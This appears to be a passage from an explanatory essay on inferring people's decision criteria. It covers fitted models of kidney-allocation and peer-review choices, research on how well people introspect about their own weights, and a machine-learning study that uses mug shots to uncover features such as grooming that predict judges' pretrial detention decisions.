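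Three choices per person are far too few to check whether people followed the rules they described. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, therefore worked from larger sets of choices and tried to learn such rules directly. Their models have two stages. The first converts each fact about a patient into points using a curve learned from the person's choices. The second adds the points and turns the difference between the patients into a probability of choosing one over the other:

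$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma\left(\sum_i \big[h_i(a_i) - h_i(b_i)\big]\right)$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two patients' values on feature $i$, $h_i$ is the curve for that feature, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that gives one half when the totals are equal. If every curve is a straight line and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, the model is logistic regression, the standard weighted sum for yes-or-no decisions. A curve that jumps at one dependent and then stays flat represents the "any dependents" rule. The curves can also depend on another feature, so life expectancy could count differently for patients with and without dependents.

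The researchers fitted separate models to the choices of 15 people in one existing study and 40 in another. They did the same for five simulated decision-makers that they had programmed with rules from the interviews. They trained each model on 70 percent of one decision-maker's choices, and the table shows the average share of the remaining choices that the models predicted correctly.

| Model | 15 people | 40 people | Simulated |
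|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Neural network | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Random forest | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Decision tree | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

The two-stage model clearly outperformed logistic regression only for the simulated decision-makers, which were designed to use thresholds. For real people, the two models performed about equally well. This could mean that few participants used thresholds, or that a straight line approximates a threshold well enough to predict most choices.

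According to the two-stage model, one participant, P4, cared most about dependents and alcohol, largely ignored past crimes, and treated the step from no dependents to one as much more important than the step from one to two. In this model, the years of life that a patient would gain mattered only if the patient had no dependents. Logistic regression showed only that dependents and alcohol counted for a lot and crimes for little. Yet the two-stage model predicted 78 percent of P4's choices and logistic regression 76 percent, and each figure varied by 4 or 5 points from one random split of the data to the next. P4 may well have used the more detailed rules in the two-stage model, but the accuracy figures hardly support them. A better check would be to show P4 new pairs of patients who differ only in having one dependent or two.

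The simulated decision-makers are a useful test because their rules are known. The first gives a point to the patient who would gain more years of life, to each patient with dependents and to each patient who has waited more than six years, then adds random noise. The two-stage model recovered both thresholds, which were hard to see in logistic regression or a decision tree. But it cannot represent the rule about years of life exactly. Under that rule, a patient who would gain 15 years leads one who would gain 10 by one point, and a patient who would gain 10 leads one who would gain 5 by one point, but 15 years also leads 5 by only one point. If each patient's points came from a curve, that last lead would have to be two points. The model was still slightly more accurate than the alternatives for this decision-maker, predicting 76 percent of choices correctly, compared with 74 percent for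 logistic regression.

Cousins and colleagues call their models "cognitively faithful", partly because they prove that choices meeting a few conditions can be written in the two-stage form. One condition is that the order in which the patients appear makes no difference. Another is that the chance of choosing A over C follows from the chances of choosing A over B and B over C. A person's choices could meet these conditions without the person going through two stages, just as the officer in the 4-2-1 example could have decided without adding up points. The researchers ask whether such a model matches the process people actually use or an idealized version of it.

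Whether a model describes how a person made a decision matters in practice. In a 2025 version of the paper, Cousins and colleagues point out that some shortcuts come from fatigue and do not belong in a model meant to assist the person later. Someone who can see such a shortcut in the model can replace it with a rule they prefer.

### A perfect fit with the importance reversed

The examples so far leave the criteria more or less intact, even where the process is uncertain. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, show that the wrong form of model can also reverse which of two criteria appears to matter more. Their proof includes numbers that make a simple example. Imagine a panel that scores grant proposals from 0 to 1 according to whether they are feasible and whether they are novel:

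| Proposal | Panel's score | Received any? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | Yes |
| Feasible only | 0.25 | Yes |
| Novel only | 0 | No |
| Both | 1 | Yes |

Feasibility matters more to this panel. On its own it earns 0.25, while novelty on its own earns nothing. Adding feasibility to a novel proposal raises the score by 1, while adding novelty to a feasible one raises it by 0.75. But nobody has submitted a proposal that is novel and infeasible, so a researcher who fits a weighted sum gets:

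$$\text{score} = 0.25 \times \text{feasible} + 0.75 \times \text{novel}$$

This equation exactly predicts every score the panel has given, and it gives novelty three times the weight of feasibility. The first novel but infeasible proposal would show that the equation is wrong, because it predicts 0.75 and the panel would give 0.

An uneven mix of proposals can also make a model assign different weights to criteria that a panel treats alike. Suppose another panel gives 1 to proposals that are both feasible and novel and 0 to all others, so it treats the two criteria alike. It receives 30 proposals that are only feasible, 10 that are only novel and 10 that are both. Kitch and Shah's formula, for an equation with no constant term, then gives feasibility a weight of about 0.14 and novelty 0.43. If the researcher adds a constant to the equation and the panel also receives 10 proposals with neither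 quality, the weights become 0.4 and 0.6, which are closer to each other but still unequal.

These examples show that a reversal can happen, but not how often. They are a reason to check a model's form before interpreting its weights, which many researchers don't do. Kitch and Shah cite a 2025 survey of 83 biomedical papers that used linear regression, only 15 of which had directly checked whether the relationship was linear.

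The usual remedy is to add interactions or curves to the equation, but Kitch and Shah prove that even very flexible equations of this kind cannot fully capture some preferences. They describe the resulting error as equivalent to random guessing "up to a constant factor". With the constant in their proof, however, the guaranteed average squared error is only 1/18,432 on a scale from 0 to 1, or a typical miss of less than one hundredth of the scale. The theorem therefore shows that more data will not always remove the error, but it does not show that the error is large.

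### Assuming only that better is never worse

Kitch and Shah's own method makes one assumption, which is that raising a criterion never lowers the overall score. Statisticians call such a function monotone. It can include thresholds, curves and criteria that count only in combination. The drawback is that so flexible a model can easily fit noise, so the method also pulls it towards a weighted sum. It chooses a monotone function $f$ and a linear function $g$ that together minimize:

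$$\text{average of } (f(x)-y)^2 \;+\; \lambda \times \text{average of } (f(x)-g(x))^2$$

The first part measures how far the predicted scores are from the actual scores $y$, and the second measures how far $f$ is from the weighted sum $g$. If $\lambda$ is zero, only the monotone assumption constrains the model, and if it is infinite, the model must be linear. The researchers try a range of values for $\lambda$ on three quarters of the data and keep the one that best predicts the remaining quarter.

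In simulations where the overall score depended on the weaker of two criteria, linear regression had 1.2 times the error of the monotone method with 50 evaluations and over 13 times the error with 1,000. When the true rule was a weighted sum, the two methods performed about equally well. The monotone method is more flexible, but it needs more data with each added criterion. Leaving aside slowly changing terms, halving the guaranteed limit on its error takes about 8 times as many evaluations with three criteria and 64 times as many with six. Few individuals have that many recorded decisions, so the method suits large groups better than single clinicians like those studied in the 1960s.

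Kitch and Shah used 332,349 Tripadvisor hotel reviews from 2019 in which guests gave an overall rating and six more specific ones, for things like service and location. The monotone method predicted the overall ratings with 12 percent less squared error than linear regression. Most of the error was variation that no monotone function of the six ratings could remove, and the method eliminated 69 percent of the rest. The resulting curves also show that the effect of improving a rating can depend on its starting level, which a single weight would hide. With the other ratings at three stars, improving service from one star to two made a large difference, while improving it from four to five made almost none.

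### What reviewers reward at a conference

Kitch and Shah then applied the method to 75,859 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. Reviewers score each paper from 1 to 4 for soundness, presentation and contribution, and give an overall rating from 0 to 10 in steps of two. Contribution accounted for 47 percent of the three scores' predictive power, followed by soundness and then presentation.

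The reviewers' ratings did not follow a weighted sum. The best value of $\lambda$ was zero, and the fully linear model had a larger error than any other model tried. Raising one score by a point added about 0.4 to the overall rating when the other two scores were 1 or 2, and about 1.2 when they were 3 or 4.

Kitch and Shah take this to mean that the value of one quality depends on the others. That is a fair description of the ratings, but more than one process could produce them. Reviewers might think a strong contribution is worth little in an unsound paper. Or they might add up the three scores and then use the top of the overall scale more generously than the bottom, so that every improvement would raise the overall score more for a paper that was already strong. The overall decision might also come first, since the same reviewer gives all four scores, and someone who has decided to reject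 a paper may lower its contribution score to match.

The group's model can also identify individual reviews that depart from it. For each review, Kitch and Shah compared the reviewer's rating with the rating the model gives for that reviewer's three scores. They call the gap "commensuration bias", from the philosopher Carole Lee's term for inconsistency in how reviewers turn separate qualities into one number. The median gap was about 0.8 points on the 10-point scale, and 1 percent of reviews had a gap of more than 3 points.

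To see whether gaps like these affect which papers get in, the researchers simulated a conference that accepts the 29 percent of papers with the highest average ratings, matching the actual acceptance rate. When they replaced every rating with the one the group's model implied, nearly 16 percent of the decisions changed.

This figure estimates how much depends on how reviewers combine their scores, and it comes from a simplified process. At the real conference, area chairs make the decisions and can overrule the average. Many papers are also close to the line. In the same simulation, about 30 percent of decisions would flip if one randomly chosen reviewer moved their rating by one step. Some of the 16 percent may also be decisions that the reviewers got right. A reviewer who notices that a paper repeats earlier work, or that its main experiment has ethical problems, may lower the overall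 rating even if the objection doesn't fit any of the three scores. The model treats this departure from the group the same way as a careless one.

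## How well people know their own criteria

If people could state their criteria accurately, an interview would be quicker than fitting equations to their decisions. Since at least 1960, psychologists have tested people's accuracy by asking them how much each cue matters and comparing these stated weights with the weights in a model of their decisions.

Hoffman had people divide 100 points among the cues. They found this easy and were generally confident in their answers, whether or not they thought a weighted sum could describe how they judged. For the two people who had judged intelligence from nine cues, Hoffman compared the points with each cue's relative weight, meaning its share of the variance explained. The points matched the relative weights well for one person but not for the other, whose points differed most from the weights on three cues.

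Hoffman's formula may well explain the mismatch, since relative weights can be misleading when cues overlap. A badly fitting equation can't be the reason, because the equation fitted better for the person whose points didn't match the weights.

Psychologist D gave an elaborate account of how he made his ratings, but it predicted them slightly less well than a plain weighted sum did (0.88 against 0.91). Hoffman compared the importance D gave to each part of that account with the weights that best reproduced his ratings, and found that D had overrated both of the paired scales. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are, but admitted that it was "perhaps reckless" to generalize from one person.

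Later studies found much the same tendency. *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management* (Harries, 1995) reviews them and reports average correlations between stated and fitted weights of 0.2 to about 0.7. People tend to spread their stated weights too evenly. In a 1970 study, 98 percent of participants said they had used all four available cues, but the fitted equations suggested that only 26 percent had.

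### The argument against introspection

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that such errors are to be expected, because people have little or no direct access to the thinking behind their judgments. Their argument has four steps:

1. People often can't say correctly what influenced a judgment or choice.
2. They answer readily all the same, so their answers must come from somewhere. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people consult their theories about what would plausibly cause such a response.
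3. These theories are sometimes right. People will therefore report an influence correctly when it is noticeable and plausible, and miss it when it is not.
4. An outsider who holds the same theories should be able to explain a person's choice as well as the person can. If so, there is no reason to think that the person has any special access.

Much of their evidence for the first step came from experiments in which people changed without noticing. In one, volunteers agreed to repeat a learning task while receiving electric shocks. Those who were given only a weak reason learned faster and reacted less to the shocks physically, as if they had persuaded themselves that the shocks weren't so bad. But they didn't report significantly less pain than the others. In another, by Bem and McConnell, people wrote essays against their own opinions and shifted towards what they had written. When the researchers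 asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion.

In the most famous example, researchers posing as consumer surveyors showed passers-by four identical pairs of stockings and asked which was best. *What We Don't Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People* reports that people preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by about four to one. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2020), nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

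The experiment measured the effect of position on the group and compared it with what individuals said, so it shows that some of the denials were wrong but not which ones. Someone who picked the left-most pair and denied favouring the right was probably correct, and even some of those who picked the right-most pair would have chosen it wherever it lay.

### What the shoppers could have known

In 1978 Smith and Miller objected that no evidence could refute the argument as Nisbett and Wilson had stated it. Even a correct report could be dismissed as a theory that happened to be right, while a wrong one was taken to show that people lack access to their mental processes. Smith and Miller also reanalysed one of the supporting experiments, by Nisbett and Bellows, and found clear evidence that participants had such access. They thought researchers should ask when people have it, rather than whether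 they do.

They also questioned whether position was the shoppers' reason. Newell and Shanks (2014) develop this objection in *Unconscious influences on decision making*. Suppose a shopper looks at the stockings from left to right and prefers each new pair to the one before unless it is worse. Since the pairs are identical, she ends up with the last one. Her rule concerns only quality, so she is right to give quality as her reason. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the last. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that choice.

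This is plausible, but nobody asked the shoppers whether they had compared the pairs in this way. One test would be to have some people start from the right. If they favoured the left-most pair, the preference came from the order in which they looked.

Even if Newell and Shanks are correct, moving a pair of stockings would have changed its chances of being chosen, and the shoppers couldn't report this. They may have known the rule they followed without knowing everything that affected which pair it led them to choose. A shopkeeper who wanted to know what affects sales would still have learned more from the shoppers' choices than from the interviews.

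*Telling Just What We Know (2025)*, a philosophical re-reading of the experiment, argues that sceptics expect introspection to reveal the causes of a decision process, when its proper target is the process itself, and that they confuse introspection with reasoning about a decision or looking back on it. Both points weaken the experiment as evidence about introspection. They are less help to someone studying criteria, who wants to know the causes of decisions and usually has to ask about them afterwards.

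Newell and Shanks set four requirements for a fair test of what people know about their decisions:

- **Reliability.** Things that don't affect the decisions, such as a wish to look good, shouldn't affect the answers either.
- **Relevance.** The questions should be about information that actually bears on the decision.
- **Immediacy.** Researchers should ask during the task, if this doesn't disturb it, or as soon afterwards as possible.
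- **Sensitivity.** The conditions should make it easy to remember, for example by showing people the same cues again.

Dividing up 100 points does poorly on several of these. People do it once, often after hundreds of decisions, and may report how much each cue matters to the outcome rather than how much they relied on it. In a 2006 study that Newell and Shanks describe, Lagnado and colleagues instead had people rate, after every prediction, how much they had relied on each cue. These ratings correlated strongly with the fitted weights, and in a further experiment, giving the ratings did not change how accurately people predicted.

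Newell and Shanks conclude that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences in the areas they reviewed. In a published reply, Sher and Winkielman say this conclusion is too strong. If people can report only part of what their minds process, some mismatches between the criteria they report and the criteria they apply will remain, however good the questions are.

### Doctors who thought they used more than they did

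Evans, Harries and colleagues (1995), in *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*, tested family doctors around Plymouth in England. Each doctor saw 130 imaginary patients with raised cholesterol, described by 13 cues, and rated how likely they were to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug. Afterwards, an interviewer described the two ends of each cue's range and asked which end would make the doctor more likely to prescribe and how much the cue had mattered, from 0 to 10. The researchers had made the cues almost uncorrelated, so overlap between them was not a serious problem.

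The table gives the results for six of the cues. The stated weights come from 34 doctors and the fitted ones from 33.

| Cue | Said it favoured prescribing | Significant positive fitted weight | Median stated weight | Mean fitted weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol level | 34 | 31 | 9 | 0.38 |
| Patient's attitude to treatment | 27 | 16 | 6 | 0.17 |
| Diabetes | 28 | 20 | 7 | 0.15 |
| Signs of arteriosclerosis | 28 | 6 | 6 | 0.09 |
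| Family history of heart disease | 31 | 7 | 7 | 0.06 |
| High blood pressure | 27 | 7 | 6 | 0.06 |

Almost all the doctors said that family history mattered, but its weight was statistically significant for only seven of them. That comparison overstates the discrepancy, because some of the others may have used family history too little for the analysis to detect. If an equation with 13 cues explains half the variation in 130 ratings, a standardized weight has to reach about 0.13 to be significant.

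Still, the doctors were wrong about how much these cues mattered. They gave diabetes and family history the same median weight, although diabetes had about two and a half times the effect. They also gave the patient's attitude no more weight than high blood pressure, although attitude had nearly three times the effect. Family history and blood pressure are medical risk factors, unlike the patient's attitude, so the doctors may have partly reported what they thought a good doctor should consider, much as Nisbett and Wilson would predict.

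Doctors mostly erred by saying they used cues that they didn't use. They were usually right about the cues they said they weren't using. The interviews therefore overstated the number of criteria but missed few of those on the list. Doctors freely reported even a criterion they might have preferred to hide. Nineteen said they were less likely to treat smokers, though only 11 had a significant fitted weight in that direction. They commonly said there was little point in helping people who wouldn't help themselves.

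However, the interviewer had read out all 13 cues, so the results show only how well doctors can rate criteria that someone else has named. They don't cover criteria missing from the list.

Doctors may claim to use cues that hardly affect their decisions because they remember looking at them. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions (2000)* describes an experiment in which 30 doctors chose which facts to see about each patient. Their stated weights resembled how often they looked at each cue more than how much it affected their prescriptions. For example, a doctor who always checks the family history may call it important even if it seldom changes the prescription. In the thesis, Harries found support for this explanation and for the idea that doctors report an ideal policy rather than the one they follow.

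Doctors sometimes do better. In *Factors influencing GPs' decisions on the treatment of hypercholesterolaemic patients (2000)*, Swedish doctors made similar decisions from descriptions of real cases, and the researchers judged their insight to be good. The doctors had less to keep track of, since there were only eight cues and most doctors used two or three. But only 38 of the 60 doctors approached took part, and these volunteers may have been unusually thoughtful about prescribing.

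### Recognizing a policy without being able to state it

Reilly and Doherty used an easier test in studies published in 1989 and 1992. They asked people to pick out their own policy from a set that included other people's, with each policy shown as a profile of the weights fitted to one person's judgments. Newell and Shanks report that participants did far better than chance, and that Reilly and Doherty called the degree of insight "astonishing". But the same people's stated weights matched their fitted weights only poorly or moderately, and the fitted weights predicted new judgments better than the stated ones for almost every participant.

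The two results are compatible because stating a policy requires a person to recall many decisions, summarize them and turn the summary into numbers, while recognizing one only requires noticing which profile looks most familiar. People can similarly pick out a face they couldn't describe.

For example, suppose a loan officer's fitted weights are 60 for income, 30 for savings and 10 for age, but she states them as 40, 35 and 25, giving age two and a half times its fitted weight. She then sees her fitted profile beside two others, 20-60-20 and 30-10-60, and picks the one closest to her stated weights. The differences between her stated weights and her own profile add up to 40 points, compared with 50 and 70 for the others, so she picks correctly. If the other officers' policies were more like hers, she could easily have picked the wrong one.

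How well people recognize their own policies therefore depends on how much the policies differ, and sometimes a single distinctive feature may be enough. A doctor who knows he is unusually hard on smokers could look for the chart with a large negative bar for smoking and ignore the rest.

Harries and colleagues gave the Plymouth doctors a similar test ten months after they made their decisions. Each of 32 doctors saw 12 bar charts of fitted weights, including their own, and chose the three that seemed closest to their policy. They did the same with 12 charts of stated weights. By guessing, they would have included their own chart 25 percent of the time. They included it 48 percent of the time for fitted weights and 50 percent for stated weights.

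Newell and Shanks count this as evidence of self-insight, since the doctors clearly beat chance. But even with three guesses, the doctors failed to recognize their own policy about half the time. They were no better at recognizing the weights they had stated. Ten months had passed, so poor memory may have limited their success with both sets of charts.

### Choosing homes and films

The most thorough recent test had more favourable results. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, recruited 300 Americans for each of three studies and analysed data from about 240 in each. Participants made 100 choices between two options, each described by nine cues. Two studies used imaginary homes to rent, with cues such as size and traffic. The third used real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen.

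Participants knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose, but not that they would have to report it. Afterwards they rated how much they had cared about each cue. They also read descriptions of three shortcuts and rated how well each described what they had done:

- relying on a single cue;
- counting every cue they used equally;
- noting only which option was better on each cue, and not by how much.

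The researchers fitted models with and without these shortcuts to each person's choices. The standard model, which uses graded weights and takes the size of each difference into account, best described only 40 percent of participants. Earlier studies assumed that everyone judged this way, so they would have scored some accurate reports as wrong.

| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, different pairs | Films |
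|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation of stated and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used a single cue | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Reported all three shortcuts correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half the participants in the home studies used only one cue, which is easy to report, but the correlations stayed high when the researchers excluded these participants. They also stayed high when the researchers excluded cues that participants said they had ignored. People knew less about their shortcuts than about their weights, although they were right two to three times as often as the one in six expected by chance.

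Morris and colleagues also tested Nisbett and Wilson's argument by comparing participants with outside observers. They showed each of 421 observers all of one participant's choices, and paid the observers according to how accurately they worked out that person's weights and shortcuts. The participants got no such bonus but were still more accurate, with an average correlation 0.17 higher than the observers' for homes and 0.25 higher for films.

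This is good evidence against the fourth step of the argument. It doesn't prove that the participants looked inward, because they might have used other knowledge about themselves, such as how they had chosen homes before. But people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers who were demographically similar to their participant did no better than others.

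The results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the home studies to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44 between stated and fitted weights. Only three predicted a correlation as high as 0.80. Senior faculty were furthest off, with an average prediction of 0.32.

Individuals' accuracy about their own criteria ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and nothing the researchers measured reliably predicted it, including how insightful people thought they were. So a bank can't identify the loan officers who know their own criteria by asking them how insightful they are.

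These findings conflict less with the stocking experiment than they seem to. The nine cues were labeled and in plain view, and all were sensible reasons for choosing a home or a film. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report such influences correctly. The shoppers were not given position as a possible reason, and few would have thought it a good one. Morris and colleagues themselves warn that people may be less aware of cues that are presented less explicitly, and that in choices about other people they may be unaware of their biases or unwilling to admit them.

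### What a gap between stated and fitted weights means

A gap between the weights people state and the weights fitted to their decisions may come from the fitted model rather than from poor self-insight. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that researchers usually treat the fitted weights as the truth and the stated ones as the attempt to match it, although both are attempts to recover how the person decided. Rakow and colleagues had once built a statistical model that used seven cues to predict whether a university would offer applicants a place. When they analysed its predictions as they would a person's decisions, only five of the cues came out as significant. The usual standard would treat this mismatch as a lack of self-insight, even though the model used all seven cues.

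A doctor's stated weights may differ from the weights fitted to their decisions only because the decisions are noisy. To check, researchers can simulate a doctor who follows the stated weights exactly, add as much noise as the real doctor shows on repeated cases, and fit an equation to the simulated decisions. If the resulting weights differ from the stated ones by as much as the real doctor's did, the gap is not evidence of poor self-knowledge.

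This check will miss some faults in a model, such as the averaging that occurs when people substitute one cue for another. Newell and Shanks give the example of a doctor who treats excess weight and high blood pressure as interchangeable. In invented cases where the two are uncorrelated, the doctor may truthfully call both very important while the equation gives each only a moderate weight. Consistent with this, Reilly and Doherty found that stated and fitted weights agreed better when the cues were correlated as they are in real life.

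People can also misdescribe their criteria because the question is unclear. A loan officer can't give a definite answer to "How important is income?" unless she knows whether the applicants' incomes differ by a thousand dollars or a hundred thousand, and whether "important" means important to her decision or to the risk of default. Better questions can make people's descriptions much more accurate. Newell and Shanks cite Ikomi and Guion (2000), who used structured interviews to draw out flight instructors' policies. For 12 of the 19 instructors, the policy they described predicted their judgments better than the fitted weights did.

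A gap between stated and modeled weights is good evidence of poor self-knowledge if it remains when the model predicts new decisions about as well as the person's own consistency allows, and when different ways of asking give the same answer. A more direct test doesn't use weights. A researcher could ask a doctor how much more likely she would be to prescribe if a particular patient had a family history of heart disease, then slip both versions of the file into a later batch of cases. If she repeatedly predicts a difference of 30 percentage points and her ratings differ by 2, the equation and the rating scale can't explain the mismatch.

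## Finding criteria that no one had named

A regression can only weigh the cues that a researcher has listed. If the Plymouth doctors also respond to something outside the 13 listed cues, such as a tired voice, neither the interviews nor the equations would show it.

One way around this is to give the model the raw material, such as a photograph or the full text of an application, instead of a list of facts taken from it. Researchers usually use a neural network, a model that passes its input through layers of simple calculations and can have millions of adjustable weights. The network can pick up any pattern in a photograph that correlates with the decisions, including patterns no one has named.

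But people can't yet use a pattern like this as a criterion. The weights in an image network start from single pixels, which mean nothing on their own, unlike regression variables such as income and age. Someone has to put the pattern into words before anyone can ask the decision-maker whether they endorse it, or look for it in other kinds of decisions.

### Predicting a judge from a photograph

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, developed a procedure for finding and naming such patterns. They tried it on the decisions of judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which includes Charlotte. Within a day or two of an arrest, a judge there decides whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again. The researchers used records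 of 51,751 arrests between 2017 and 2020, each with a mug shot. Judges detained about 23 percent of the defendants.

The researchers built one model from facts on file (the charge, prior record, age and gender) and a separate network that received only the mug shot. On held-out cases, the two together had an AUC of 0.780 and the network alone had 0.625. Guessing scores 0.5, so by this measure the face's share of the predictive signal is:

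$$\frac{0.625-0.5}{0.780-0.5} = 0.446$$

The face's share of the explained variance is smaller, at 0.03 out of 0.11, or about 27 percent. The face therefore accounts for between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable variation in the judges' decisions. Most of the variation wasn't predictable, and the face explains only about 3 percent of the total. Some of that 3 percent overlaps with information in the file, because a mug shot shows a person's gender and approximate age.

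Even so, judges detained defendants in the top quarter of the network's predictions 20.4 percentage points more often than those in the bottom quarter. The gap between defendants charged with violent and nonviolent crimes was only 4.8 points.

The network's predictions might have reflected only known influences on how people treat one another. To check, Ludwig and Mullainathan had people rate the mug shots for skin tone, attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness. Other participants saw pairs of mug shots matched on gender, race and age, and earned money for guessing which defendant the judge had detained. Their guesses could reflect anything they sensed in a face, including things they couldn't describe. The guesses were right 51.4 percent of the time, barely better than chance.

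Demographics, ratings and guesses together explained 22.3 percent of the variation in the network's predictions, and gender alone explained 19.5 percent. The rest of the variation evidently came partly from something else in the faces, not just from the network's own errors. When the researchers held all the known features constant, the network's predictions still helped to predict the judges' decisions, and their weight fell only from 0.70 to 0.62.

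### Changing a face to change the prediction

A common way to inspect an image network is to highlight the pixels that most affect its prediction. Ludwig and Mullainathan tried this with a network that estimates age, and the resulting map highlighted nearly the whole face, because signs of age appear almost everywhere on it. Even a more selective map might show that a cat's whiskers matter for telling cats from dogs without showing whether longer whiskers would make the animal look more like a dog.

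The researchers altered a single face until the model's prediction changed, so that people could compare the two versions. They did not show people real mug shots with high and low predictions because any two real faces differ in many ways, most of which have nothing to do with detention.

To do this, they calculated which small change to the face would raise the predicted chance of detention fastest, made that change, and repeated the process many times. If the pixels can change freely, the result soon stops looking like a face, because most arrangements of pixels aren't faces. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, describe a related problem, in which changes too slight to notice greatly alter a model's prediction. People who compared the original and altered images would then see no difference to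 name.

The researchers solved this by allowing only realistic faces. They trained a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces artificial mug shots and another learns to tell them from real ones, so that each improves in response to the other. After training, the first network can turn a short list of numbers into a realistic mug shot, and a small change in the numbers gives a similar face. The researchers then adjusted these numbers instead of the pixels. In one resulting pair, the predicted chance of detention is 13 percent for one version of a man's face and 41 percent for the other.

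The researchers first tested the procedure on age, where they knew the right answer. Participants saw pairs of faces altered to look older or younger, but weren't told how they differed. With feedback after each pair, participants picked the older face 97.8 percent of the time, and 81.5 percent of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour. This shows that the procedure can reveal a feature, though age is an easy case because everyone already knows what it looks like.

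### Leaving the naming to strangers

Ludwig and Mullainathan recruited people online who had no part in the research to look at the detention pairs and name the difference. They chose not to do this themselves because of what they call the Rorschach test problem. Researchers who already have ideas about judges may see those ideas in the images, much as patients see things in inkblots. It would then be unclear whether the discovery came from the procedure or from the researchers' imagination.

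Each of 54 participants saw 50 pairs of faces and guessed which person had the higher chance of detention. They earned money for correct answers and got feedback after every pair. At first they did little better than chance, but after 30 pairs they were right 67 percent of the time. They then described the differences they had noticed. Three research assistants who didn't know the study's findings grouped the comments by meaning, and a comment counted towards a category only if at least two of them put it there. Nearly 40 percent of participants mentioned how well-groomed the person looked.

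This agreement doesn't seem to come from a few striking images. The researchers drew each participant's 50 pairs at random from a pool of 100, so some participants had few pairs in common. When two participants had seen mostly different pairs and one named grooming, the other also named it 31 percent of the time, only slightly less often than participants in general.

But the participants might have shared a stereotype that judges jail scruffy people, and named scruffiness whatever the pictures showed. To check, the researchers had 343 other people rate about 32,000 real mug shots for grooming on a nine-point scale. Defendants rated as better groomed did have lower predicted chances of detention, so the name describes part of the pattern in the network's predictions.

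Raters agreed very little with one another, with a correlation of only 0.14 between two people's ratings of the same face. The researchers averaged about 11 ratings per face for their main results. Such noise usually hides a relationship rather than creating one, so the true link with grooming may be stronger than the measured one.

### Holding the first feature fixed

Grooming explained only about 2.5 percent of the variation in the network's predictions. To find another feature, the researchers needed pairs of faces that differed in predicted detention but not in grooming. Trying to hold grooming constant while altering each face would have been unreliable, because they could only estimate the grooming of an artificial face, and the errors would have built up over hundreds of small changes.

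The researchers instead matched each detained defendant with a released one who had the same grooming rating and skin tone, and trained a new network on the matched cases. Grooming could not distinguish the detained from the released in these data, so the network had to rely on something else. They then used the network to make new pairs of faces.

About 22 percent of the comments from 52 new participants described a wider, rounder or fuller face, which the researchers call "heavy-faced". Another set of ratings confirmed that this feature was related to the network's predictions. Although the researchers controlled for grooming, some pairs still seemed to differ slightly in grooming and perhaps in age.

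Judges released well-groomed and heavy-faced defendants more often. The table compares these differences with others in the same data.

| Groups compared | Gap in detention rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Highest and lowest quarters of the network's prediction | 20.4 |
| Men and women | 10.2 |
| Least and most heavy-faced quarters | 7.0 |
| Least and most well-groomed quarters | 5.5 |
| Violent and nonviolent charges | 4.8 |

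These differences were calculated without holding anything else constant. When the researchers controlled for the known features and both new ones together, the weight of heavy-facedness hardly changed, but the weight of grooming fell by about half and was no longer significant at the 5 percent level. This may understate the role of grooming, because the controls included ratings of competence and trustworthiness, and a tidy appearance may help make someone look competent.

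The two new features and all the known ones together explained only 27 percent of the variation in the network's predictions. With these features held constant, the predictions still had a weight of 0.58 in predicting what judges did, so the unexplained variation wasn't just error. Most of what the network found in the faces therefore remains unnamed.

More rounds might identify some of it, but the procedure can only find features people can put into words. Hegdé and Bart's volunteers learned to sort shapes but could not explain well how they did it, and participants could learn to tell faces apart in the same way. The procedure would also miss any feature the image generator cannot vary.

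### Do the judges go by these features?

The researchers also asked 15 people who worked for a public defender's office and a legal aid society how judges decide whom to detain. The interviewees talked about criminal records and judges' misunderstandings of the law, but the only aspect of appearance they mentioned was race. They then looked at pairs of real mug shots and guessed which defendant the judge had detained. Afterwards, a few mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face.

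Yet their guesses were about as accurate as the network's predictions. Each explained nearly 1.7 percent of the variation in the decisions, and together they explained 3.4 percent, so they overlapped little. The practitioners had apparently noticed things in the faces that the network missed. The sample was small and included no judges, so the result doesn't show whether a judge could have named grooming or heavy-facedness. The figures also don't describe any one judge, because the network learned from the whole county's decisions. A few judges who care a great deal about grooming could produce the same average gap as many who care a little.

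Grooming could also be a proxy for drug use, mental illness or poverty, and the judge may be responding to those. Ludwig and Mullainathan controlled for drug arrests and for raters' impressions of each defendant's mental health and socioeconomic status. They also checked whether heavy-faced defendants were just "baby-faced", a trait that had affected decisions in earlier mock trials. Both new features still predicted the judges' decisions after these checks.

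Still, it is hard to judge from a mug shot how much money someone has. The study counts defendants as released if they were required to pay cash bail and paid it within three days. Richer defendants may look tidier and also find it easier to pay, so part of the grooming gap could reflect what happened after the judge's decision. The judge also hears a police account and statements from lawyers, neither of which is in the data. Defendants who look unkempt in their mug shots may also have something damaging in the police account.

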